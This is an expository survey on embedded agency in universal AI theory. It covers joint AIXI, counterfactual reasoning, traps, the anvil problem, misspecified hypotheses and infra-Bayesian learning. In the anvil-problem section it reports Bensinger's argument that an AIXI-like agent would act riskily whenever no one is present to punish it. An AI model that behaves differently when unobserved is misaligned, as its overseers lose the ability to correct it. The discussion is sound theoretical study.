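None of these models needs an oracle. The controller has only three memory states, so it can't keep track of the five-state joint model. A controller with five memory states could track it while acting in exactly the same way, because the joint model covers actions and readings but not the controller's memory. That omission is why the model doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem that no observer can distinguish all the states of a system it belongs to.

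The small model can't predict what would happen if the controller held the bit for ten ticks. Predicting that requires the law of the hidden bit, and the controller has never held the bit that long.

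## What can an agent learn about the laws by acting?

An agent can often find out what an action does by trying it. If the laws that govern its surroundings also govern the agent, the fact that it took the action is evidence about those laws even before the agent observes the action's effects.

Suppose an agent is considering two possible laws and gives each a probability of 1/2. Under law A, an agent in its present state presses a certain button 90 per cent of the time, and under law B only 10 per cent. The agent presses it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of law A is now

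$$\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}=0.9$$

although the button hasn't done anything yet. Suppose a press makes a light turn green with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, and otherwise red. The agent should now expect green with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. AIXI would still say 0.5, because it treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world, which carry no information about the world's laws.

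The program in the row of cells could get evidence of this kind at every tick. If it knows which pattern of cells it consists of, it can use each of the 256 tables to predict what that pattern will do next. Suppose the program's output cell and its two neighbours are 110, and a tick later the output cell is 1. This rules out the same 128 tables as a sensor reading of 110 followed by 1.

An agent that reasons like this may start choosing actions because they would be evidence for laws it favours. Suppose law A also gives the agent 10 points whatever it does, law B gives it nothing, and pressing the button loses it 1 point. Law A is 90 per cent likely if the agent presses and 10 per cent likely if it doesn't, so it expects 9 − 1 = 8 points from pressing and only 1 point from not pressing. It therefore presses, although the only effect of pressing on its score is to lower it by 1 point. Evidential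 decision theory recommends pressing, while causal decision theory recommends not pressing. Evidential theorists can reply that the laws presumably influence the choice through considerations the agent can inspect, and that once it has inspected them, pressing may give it no further evidence about the laws.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that learns from its own actions. Joint AIXI has one universal prior over whole histories, in which actions alternate with percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). Each hypothesis νᵢ predicts both. Write h for the history so far, a for the action the agent has just taken and e for the next percept. The agent's forecast is

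$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

where wᵢ is the hypothesis's prior weight and ξ is the mixture of all of them. The formula on the right is Bayes' theorem for a history that includes actions. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's latest action better than the others did, as law A did with the button. Joint AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to these forecasts.

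A law's good predictions of the agent's actions can outweigh its bad predictions of percepts. Suppose the agent presses the button in every round and the light turns red every time. Each press multiplies the odds in favour of law A by 9, and each red light divides them by 4. After ten rounds the odds are about 3,300 to 1 for law A, and the agent confidently expects a green light even though every light so far has been red.

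A longer list of hypotheses can correct this if it includes a law C that predicts presses as A does and lights as B does. C's weight relative to A's grows by a factor of 4 each round, so even if C takes 10 more bits to describe, it catches up after five rounds. But the universal prior doesn't always contain the combination the agent needs. The part of a hypothesis that predicts actions may be impossible for a program to approximate from below, as Solomonoff's own forecasts are, and then the prior doesn't include that part as a separate hypothesis.

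Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in about the simplest possible environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They take the sequence that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane built to make Solomonoff's predictor fail, and treat its odd-numbered bits as actions and its even-numbered bits as percepts. If the actions follow this sequence, the total probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the percepts falls to zero. Dominance prevents this failure in AIXI's own mixture. If the copying environment takes 10 bits to describe, the total probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the percepts never falls below 1/1,024.

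The rescaling that makes Solomonoff's predictor work on partial laws without chance also fixes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with rescaling, the forecast probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, however the actions are chosen. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance. Rescaling can't help a predictor that gives more probability to the wrong percept, so in the copying environment joint AIXI's mixture must already have given more to the right one. The rest of the probability was missing because it belonged to programs that had written the action and might never write anything again.

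The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst possible actions because joint AIXI is harder to compute than anything on its list, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about what it will do. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever cause the failure. An agent that is a program in a deterministic computable world couldn't cause it, because the agent's whole history would be computable and Solomonoff's convergence result would apply. Reflective AIXI avoids the difficulty because its list includes its own behaviour.

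Self-AIXI avoids this problem by keeping separate, independent priors over policies and environments. Its hypotheses then include every combination of policy and environment, but it never treats an action as evidence about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise, in which a hypothesis may use the actions to predict percepts but gains or loses weight only according to how well it predicts the percepts. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's, so it can learn the copying environment whatever the actions are.

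### What if the agent had acted differently?

To choose an action, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each alternative. Soares asks what this could mean for a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, where the part labelled "agent" never produces any output but its actual one. In the row of cells, the starting row and the table determine the program's output. Suppose the output is 0. If it had been 1, either the starting row would have been different or some cell would not have followed the table.

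In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis chose the second answer. He thought that if he had raised a hand that he in fact kept down, the past would have been the same until shortly before, when a small event would have broken the actual laws. He denied that this gives anyone the power to break laws, because the event would come before he raised his hand, and raising the hand wouldn't cause it.

The other answer keeps the laws and changes the past all the way back. In the row of cells, an output after t ticks can depend on 2t + 1 starting cells, and changing any of them may change much more than the output. Sometimes no suitable past exists, because under most of the 256 tables, some rows cannot arise from any earlier row.

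The choice between these answers affects how an agent should bet on the laws of physics. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, published an example in 2013. In a simplified version, you must bet for or against a deterministic system of laws L, and you get 1 point if you are right. The table shows the points each bet would earn if Lewis is correct.

| Actual situation | Bet for L | Bet against L |
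|---|---|---|
| L holds, and you will bet for it | 1 | 1 |
| L holds, and you will bet against it | 0 | 0 |
| L doesn't hold | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, you bet for L and win. If you had bet against L, some event would have violated L, so you would have won that bet too. In the middle row, by the same reasoning, you lose either way. Betting against L is never worse and sometimes better, so a causal decision theorist who agrees with Lewis should bet against L even when 99.99 per cent sure that L is true.

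Evidential decision theory sensibly advises betting for L if L is more likely than not, assuming that your choice of bet isn't itself evidence about L. A causal theory that keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary gives the same advice. But most causal theorists want to keep the past fixed, and Ahmed describes another bet that is a problem for their view. Let P be the statement that the past determined that you would take bet 2. Bet 1 wins 10 points if P is true and loses 1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins 1 point if P is true and loses 10 if it is false. If the past is fixed, bet 1 is 9 points better whether P is true or false. In a deterministic world, however, P is false for everyone who takes bet 1 and true for everyone who takes bet 2, so bet 1 always loses a point and bet 2 always wins one.

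Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that people deliberating have to treat their options as open, so they can't also take it as settled that the laws have fixed their choice. That may be right about deliberation, but an embedded agent that considers deterministic laws can't leave its own actions out of them. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism instead varies what the agent's program outputs.

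### Experiments that allow only one attempt

Suppose the program in the row of cells has seen every pattern except 101. Two tables still fit what it has seen, and if 101 never appears by itself, they will stay equally likely however long the program watches. The program can find out which table is right by setting three cells to 101. But if the missing entry is a 1, the change might spread by one cell per tick and destroy the program.

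A trap is a mistake from which an agent can't recover. No method of learning is safe against every possible trap, however much computing power it has. Imagine two buttons and two possible laws. Under one law, the left button destroys the agent and the right button earns 100 points, and under the other law the buttons are reversed. The agent can find out which law holds only by pressing a button. Either button destroys the agent under one of the laws, choosing by coin toss gives a 50 per cent chance of destruction under both, and pressing nothing gives up the 100 points.

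A passive predictor doesn't face this problem because it sees the next bit even if its last prediction was wrong. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes only by a constant. For an agent that acts, a bad choice of machine can do unlimited harm. Suppose the machine gives 3/4 of the prior to worlds in which leaving a certain room ends all rewards forever, and 1/4 to worlds in which leaving raises the reward from 1 point a day to 2. The worlds look the same from inside the room. Leaving has an expected reward of half a point a day, so the agent stays. If leaving was safe, the agent loses a point every day and never gets the evidence that would change its mind.

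An agent can do better if the world gives warnings, such as small burns before large fires, or if someone else has already learned where the traps are. One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* says his children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched them.

### The anvil problem

The anvil problem concerns a trap that destroys the agent's own hardware. In a debate with an imaginary defender of AIXI, Bensinger grants that AIXI can learn a great deal about its body, including what its transistors are doing if someone gives it a scanner. But he argues that it will expect observations to continue whatever happens to that body. For instance, if AIXI has noticed that grit on the camera lens spoils its view, it might expect to see better after smashing the camera.

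The defender suggests that the designers could train AIXI to stay away from cliffs and anvils by reducing its reward whenever it approaches a cliff or lifts an anvil. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn only when people press the punishment button, and would ignore any danger its trainers had overlooked. It would also notice that the punishments depend on someone being there to give them, so it would have reason to try the cliff when nobody was there to punish it.

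Bensinger argues that even if the designers let the programs on AIXI's list stop, the shortest programs that fit its experience would predict that nothing will stop for good, as long as nothing in that experience ever has. This is because a program that can write 0, write 1 or stop is more complicated than one that can only write 0 or 1. He compares AIXI to a person who, after several strange accidents with a toaster, wonders whether the universe will end at the next attempt to make toast.

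### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI already gives some probability to an ending. Its prior is a semimeasure, and they interpret the shortfall in its probabilities for the next percept as the probability of death:

$$L(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

If the possible percepts after some action have a total probability of 0.7, for example, the agent gives itself a 30 per cent chance of dying. An agent without a next percept can't take another action, because its policy needs a complete history as input. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent values every policy exactly as if it entered a permanent state with zero reward when it died, without anyone having to define death or assign it a value.

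The question is then whether AIXI gives enough weight to hypotheses in which its observations end. Wyeth points out in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* that a program can also end the observations by running forever without writing more output, and that such a program could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

Bridge hypotheses suggest how a program could predict that AIXI's observations will end. Suppose a program simulates the laws of physics and copies out AIXI's observations. If it copies the light arriving at a certain place, it will keep producing output after the anvil falls. If it copies each new entry in a certain memory, it will output nothing more once that memory is destroyed. The second program needs no special instruction to stop, so predicting an ending doesn't always take extra bits. Which program is shorter depends on the agent's hardware and on the programming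 language.

Bensinger's imaginary defender also replies that AIXI's list includes programs that reason about AIXI's hardware as well as any human expert, and that AIXI will come to rely on these programs if they predict better than the others. This is much like Yudkowsky's answer to Dai about halting oracles.

Bensinger answers that AIXI can judge experts only by how well they have predicted its observations so far. He says that for every expert that predicts the observations will end, there is a simpler program that has made the same predictions up to now but predicts that they will continue. AIXI cannot tell from its observations before the anvil falls which prediction is right.

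The commenters disagree about whether the rival program is simpler. One argues that the program has to make an exception to the laws of physics for a single lump of matter, which takes extra bits. Another replies that every hypothesis on AIXI's list must single out that lump anyway, because AIXI's observations come from it. The second commenter also imagines AIXI running on several machines in different places. It could then learn from experience that destroying one machine ends its observations and actions there. This seems a promising way for AIXI to learn about the danger gradually, though it would still have to extrapolate from losing some machines to losing all of them.

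### What survivors learn

AIXI may also come to believe that a dangerous world is safe. Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a safe version of it, which predicts the same percepts but rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, leaving no chance of death. Each time the agent survives a risk, it gives the safe version more weight relative to the risky one. It can't update on its own death, which would be evidence for the risky version.

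Suppose an action kills an agent 10 per cent of the time, and the agent at first considers this risk 1,000 times as probable as no risk. Each survival multiplies these odds by 0.9. After 66 survivals the odds are about even, and after 132 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of safety. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero in this way along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk.

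The agent applies Bayes' theorem correctly. If there are 1,000 agents in risky worlds for every one in a safe world, about one of the 1,000 survives 66 rounds, and so does the one in the safe world. A survivor who began with those odds is therefore right to think that its world is equally likely to be risky or safe. But a survivor in a risky world grows more confident that its world is safe, even though its chance of dying in the next round remains 10 per cent.

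A cautious agent can stay uncertain about the dangers it avoids. If one action is perfectly safe and another is a jump off a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence about what a jump would do. It becomes sure that it will go on living while still thinking that a jump might kill it.

### Ignorance instead of death

The missing probability may have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that Solomonoff's list has to include programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can find and remove them all. A program that stops may just have failed as a predictor. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's real chance of dying.

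They suggest treating it as ignorance. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent an uncertainty no single distribution expresses. Here, it contains every distribution that shares out the missing probability among the possible continuations in some way. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set:

$$V=\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

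where p ranges over the credal set and u is the utility of the whole history. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation pays nothing forever, so this rule gives the same value as death does.

The two interpretations differ when the lowest reward isn't zero. In an example of Wyeth and Hutter's, a safe action pays 1 point at each step, and a risky one pays 2 points but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step t counts for 2^−t of its face value. An agent that always takes the safe action gets a total value of 1. One that always takes the risky action is still receiving rewards at step t with probability 2^−t, so if the ending is death, its value is

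$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3}$$

If the ending represents ignorance, even the worst continuation gives 1 point at every step, which raises the value to 4/3. The table also shows what happens if we subtract 2 from every reward.

| Policy | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | −1 |
| Always risky, ending is death | 2/3 | 0 |
| Always risky, ending is ignorance | 4/3 | −2/3 |

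Subtracting the same number from every reward shouldn't normally change what an agent does. But the value of death stays at zero, so an agent that interprets the missing probability as death switches from the safe action to the risky one. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that know their environment. Such an agent avoids certain death if no reward is negative and seeks it if every reward is negative. They suggest, tentatively, that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, though they admit that a suicidal agent is dangerous too.

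An agent that interprets the missing probability as ignorance prefers the risky action in both columns, because the value of the worst continuation moves up or down with the other rewards. The agent's values are also easier to approximate, since under certain conditions a program can approach them steadily from below. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. If the risky action really destroys the agent, preferring it in the left-hand column is a mistake.

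### When thinking is what does the damage

The agents discussed so far assume that their actions and the state of the world determine what happens to them. In the Heating Up game, the outcome also depends on how the agent computes. Soares describes a box of ten prizes that normally gives each agent one. An agent can get all ten by cracking the box open, which requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to undo. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. An agent that overheats gets 0 points, one that stays cool and takes a single prize gets 1, and one that stays cool and cracks the box gets 10.

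Suppose that cracking the box takes a million guesses and that the agent stays cool enough if it makes no more than 1,000 a minute. An agent that guesses at full speed overheats and gets nothing. One that spreads the guesses over about 17 hours gets ten prizes, although it sends the same final action to the box. A hypothesis that maps actions to percepts can't represent this difference, because the heat comes from the computation that selects the action. Joint AIXI can't represent it either, because its histories contain actions and percepts but not the computation between them. Soares adds that whether an agent could have cracked the box without overheating depends on its hardware, so scoring the agent requires first finding it in the environment.

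Orseau and Ring's 2012 theory of space-time embedded intelligence does not assume a boundary between the agent and its environment. In the theory's most extreme form, the agent is some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, and the environment can change those bits like any others. The best agent is the starting pattern of bits that leads to the best expected future.

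In the row of cells, we could search for the best 20-cell agent by trying all 1,048,576 patterns in the same surroundings. We would run each pattern under each of the 256 tables, score what happens to the row, and average the pattern's scores, weighted by our prior over the tables. A pattern that gets crushed would score badly, with no concept of death needed, and a pattern that overheats would lose its prizes in the simulation as in reality. The method can't avoid traps whose locations depend on the table, but it finds the best compromise under our prior.

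As Soares objected, we have done most of the reasoning ourselves. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness, think the theory seems to capture all the problems of being embedded but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. It doesn't specify how the winning pattern should form hypotheses or weigh evidence, or even require it to do either. The best of the million patterns might work out which table is in force, or it might be an inert block of cells that happens to survive under most of the tables.

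## What happens when the true laws are not among the agent's hypotheses?

If each cell's next value depends on five cells instead of three, the program may soon have no table left that fits its readings. It can avoid this by considering laws that involve chance. For example, 110 might turn into 1 with probability 0.3 under one law and 0.6 under another. Both laws are false, because the real law involves no chance, but no series of readings can rule either out. The program therefore goes on learning, even though every law on its list is false.

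An embedded agent should expect the true laws to be missing from its hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent. A short law helps only a little, because an agent that can only estimate the law's predictions is testing an approximation of the law, and that approximation is false.

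### The least wrong law

Suppose the two cells that the program ignores vary so irregularly that 110 turns into 1 half the time, with no pattern the program can detect. For the program, the probability of a 1 is then 0.5, but its two hypotheses put it at 0.3 and 0.6.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on a limited set of hypotheses even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give a more general version, in which belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If P gives the true probabilities and Q those of a hypothesis, the divergence is

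$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This divergence is the average evidence against Q, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that someone who knew P would get from each observation. For a fair coin, it is 0.087 nats for the hypothesis 0.3 and 0.020 nats for the hypothesis 0.6.

Each toss favours 0.6 by an average of 0.067 nats. If the program starts with even odds, the odds for 0.6 are about 800 to 1 after 50 heads in 100 tosses, and about 10^29 to 1 after 500 heads in 1,000. By then the program is almost certain of a false hypothesis. If someone offers it 55-cent tickets that pay $1 on heads, it will buy them forever and lose an average of 5 cents a ticket.

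The evidence against 0.6 is overwhelming too. That hypothesis predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, give or take 15, and there were 500. But Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the posterior doesn't show when all of them fail. The dominance bound still holds, so the program's total surprise exceeds that of the hypothesis 0.6 by at most one bit. Compared with someone who knows that the coin is fair, the program accumulates about 0.03 bits of extra surprise per toss, and the total keeps growing for as long as the tosses continue.

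Now let the hypotheses be 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails:

$$\frac{P(0.6)}{P(0.4)}=1.5^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the lead is typically around 100 in one direction or the other, which gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. With probability 1, the lead keeps returning to zero and eventually passes every limit in both directions. The program therefore becomes practically certain of 0.6, then of 0.4, and so on forever, with ever more extreme odds. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never converges.

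An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie causes the same problem for a long time. If the true chance of heads were 0.501, the agent would eventually settle on the hypothesis 0.6, but random swings would outweigh that hypothesis's advantage for roughly the first 250,000 tosses.

The first case can be harmless. An agent whose best available law is Newton's will become certain of it and predict the tides well. But the "best" law is the one that is closest on average over the observations the agent happens to make, and it may be badly wrong about rare events that matter a lot. In the second case, the agent repeatedly finds what looks like conclusive evidence for one law and then for its rival, and may rebuild its plans each time. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with miscalibrated probabilities, bad estimates of averages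 and hidden quantities, and mistakes about what causes what.

### A wrong law chooses its own data

So far the agent has only watched. When it acts, its beliefs affect what it sees, and so which wrong law fits best.

Suppose an agent can stretch a spring by 1 cm or 3 cm. It gets one point for each newton of force the spring exerts, but loses 5 points whenever it makes the longer pull. The spring exerts 2 newtons at 1 cm and 12 at 3 cm. The agent is sure that force is proportional to distance, with an unknown constant k, and that its measurements contain some random error. If it starts with short pulls, it concludes that k is 2 newtons per centimetre. It then expects a long pull to give 6 newtons, worth 1 point after the deduction, while a short pull is worth 2. So it keeps making short pulls and never finds out that a long one is worth 7.

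Everything the agent observes agrees with its law, and the law implies that short pulls are enough to measure k. Occasional experiments with long pulls may not help. If one pull in a hundred were long, the best-fitting k would rise only to about 2.17, and short pulls would still look better to the agent. An agent that started with long pulls would settle on k = 4 and keep making long pulls.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define such resting points for agents with wrong models. Let σ(a) be how often an agent takes action a. The fit of a hypothesis θ is then its divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

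$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest K. Always pulling short and always pulling long are both Berk-Nash equilibria.

Sometimes an agent can't settle on any single action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who charges either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, but the line that matches average sales has a = 42 and b = 4, outside both ranges. If the price is always 2, the best fit within those ranges is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts sales of 10 at the high price and revenue of 100. The monopolist then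 switches to the high price, sells only 2 on average, and concludes that the low price is better.

In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges the low price 35 times out of 36. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, under which both prices seem to earn about 66.7. The monopolist keeps trying both prices forever but never learns how much it sells at each.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of their kind has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, and that if behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. Behaviour does not always settle, but *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that beliefs eventually stay close to the hypotheses that fit best given the actions taken so far. For an agent with only two actions, *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the frequency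 of each action converges to an equilibrium.

### Laws that leave something open

A longer list of complete laws won't solve this problem if the agent can't store or compute the true one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes what counts as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and it is true if the actual probabilities lie anywhere in the set. It can therefore be a partial law, one that constrains some observations and says nothing about others. (Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on the same idea.)

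In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) also requires a credal set to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. As in Wyeth and Hutter's treatment of missing probability, the agent finds each action's lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then chooses the action for which this is highest. Adding mixtures to the set never changes an action's lowest expected reward, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

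Kosoy illustrates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the two bets would have to add up to $100 for each urn. If an agent's credal set for the second urn allows any chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet is worth $40 at worst, compared with $50 for the first urn. The agent can also toss a fair coin to choose the colour, which guarantees an expected $50 whatever the urn contains. Randomising can therefore help an agent that plans for the worst case, although it never improves on the best fixed action for a Bayesian.

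For an agent looking for laws, a more useful example is a stream of bits in which the even-numbered ones follow a rule and the odd-numbered ones don't follow any rule the agent can describe. Suppose each even bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and a third of the odd bits are 1. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Chance of 1, even bits | Chance of 1, odd bits | Divergence, even | Divergence, odd | Total |
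|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

B has the smaller total, so the agent becomes certain of B, although A is exactly right about the even bits. In Filan's interview, Kosoy warns that odd bits that no hypothesis describes can stop a Bayesian from learning the simple rule that the even bits follow.

An infra-Bayesian agent can instead consider the partial laws "even bits are 1 with probability 0.9" and "even bits are 1 with probability 0.6", both of which allow any values for the odd bits. The odd bits are no evidence for or against either law, and the even bits favour the correct one. The agent will learn to bet profitably on even bits if it can, but if it has to bet on one value of an odd bit, it knows only that it may lose.

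Partial laws can also resemble the conservation laws of physics. In Kosoy's example, an agent sets the traffic lights in a town whose residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips. The residents choose between the beach and the cinema according to the weather, the films showing and the lights. The agent can learn the average total number of trips without a theory of how people choose.

### Learning a partial law

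To measure learning, Kosoy compares the agent with one that already knows the true credal sets. Suppose each action a leads to an outcome whose probabilities lie in a set h*(a). In every round, nature may choose any distribution from that set, even in response to what the agent has done before. The best reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew h* is

$$V^*=\max_a\ \min_{P\in h^*(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

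and its regret after T rounds is T × V* minus its expected total reward. Kosoy proved that for a broad family of partial laws, in which the constraints are linear, regret grows at most about as fast as √T. If it were exactly √T, the agent would fall short by 0.01 a round over 10,000 rounds and by 0.001 over a million.

This standard is lower than one often used for learning against an opponent, which requires the agent to do as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy adopt the lower standard because the higher one sometimes can't be met. In some worlds with changing states, regret measured by the higher standard grows exponentially with episode length.

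Their guarantee holds whether or not the environment is hostile. Several partial laws can be true of one world, such as "at least 40 per cent of these bits are 1" and "at least 60 per cent are 1", and an agent with low regret does at least about as well as the most favourable true law on its list allows. Appel and Kosoy also give upper and lower bounds that determine for which families of partial laws regret can be limited to the order of T raised to some fixed power below 1. Their learner imitates a prediction market, somewhat as the logical inductor does, but it isn't computationally efficient.

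*Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies prediction with hypotheses that may allow several answers to the same question. Depending on the family of hypotheses, the number of mistakes in N rounds can stay below a fixed limit, grow roughly as √N, or grow at least in proportion to N, in which case the family can't be learned.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a family of problems that a program can learn efficiently. Actions and outcomes are points inside balls in many-dimensional Euclidean space, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem, and its regret grows roughly as √T.

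In a simpler version, the learner starts with a small region of average outcomes that it considers possible and chooses the action with the best worst case in that region. It repeats the action many times and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside. The learner is too optimistic at first, but becomes less so each time it enlarges the region. It never has to learn about outcomes that nature could produce but doesn't.

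Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small extensions of this family are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Because an agent inside the world has limited computing power, it may be able to use only fairly simple partial laws.

### Updating a credal set

If the agent updates by applying Bayes' theorem to every distribution in its set, it may abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $90. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, bets on red or black, and gets $90 if the bet is right.

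Before the draw, the plan to bet on black is worth $60 for certain, because it wins with all 60 of the black and yellow balls. The plan to bet on red might win only with the 30 red balls, which would make it worth $30, so the agent plans to bet on black. It then hears that the ball isn't yellow. Betting on black could now be worth nothing, because the ball must be red if the urn had no black balls. Betting on red is still worth at least $30. The agent therefore switches to red, even though it had allowed for this news when it planned to bet on black.

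The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by recording what the agent would have received if the observation had been different. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the rule in a form that a program can use. Each member of the set is a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a reward function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, each member changes as follows:

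$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

Here μL is the part of μ in which L happens, and the second term adds the expected reward g from the part in which L doesn't happen. A final rescaling leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

In the urn with y yellow balls, the offset is y dollars. Betting on black adds 60 − y dollars, for a total of $60 whatever y is. Betting on red adds $30, for a total that may be only $30, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains a single distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem. Kosoy acknowledges in Filan's interview that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule, expressed as a ranking of policies.

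The offset depends on rewards, so two agents with different goals can update differently on the same evidence. The updated set is therefore more a guide to action than a description of what the laws probably are.

### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

An agent that always prepares for the worst may earn much less than it could. Aryal and colleagues measured this in a game with two actions, one of which gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the action more likely to give a point also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which action was more likely to give a point, but none to whether the world was risky. The table gives each agent's median regret relative to the best policy for the actual world.

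| Agent | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian that expects 99% risky | 9.6 | not tested |
| Bayesian that expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, caution made the infra-Bayesian agent lose about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian, but in mostly risky ones it prevented a much larger loss. Which agent is better depends on how common risky worlds are, and the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to that. The strongest reply is Appel and Kosoy's guarantee that if the agent's list also includes a true law that rules out the danger, the agent should in the long run do about as well as that law allows. But the guarantee covers repeated rounds or episodes, so it doesn't protect against traps.

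Another objection is that someone still has to choose the sets, and an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for the urn may be as arbitrary as a probability of 0.5. If the truth lies outside every set on the list, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent is again choosing among false hypotheses. Wider sets make this less likely but weaken the guarantee, and the set of all distributions is certain to contain the truth but guarantees nothing. Defenders can answer that requiring some set on the list to contain the truth is still much weaker than requiring realizability for complete laws. Appel and Kosoy argue that in a complicated world partial laws may be much easier to specify and learn than complete ones. A robot, for instance, could have fairly exact probabilities for how objects move and only broad limits on what people do.

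Filan asks Kosoy what the agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy replies that it isn't clear what the average would be in an infinite-dimensional set, and that any average would again be a single prior, with guarantees only for worlds that match it. For example, a prior that treats the odd bits as independent fair coin tosses doesn't match a world where a third of them are 1. With a credal set, the guarantees hold as long as the truth is somewhere in the set.

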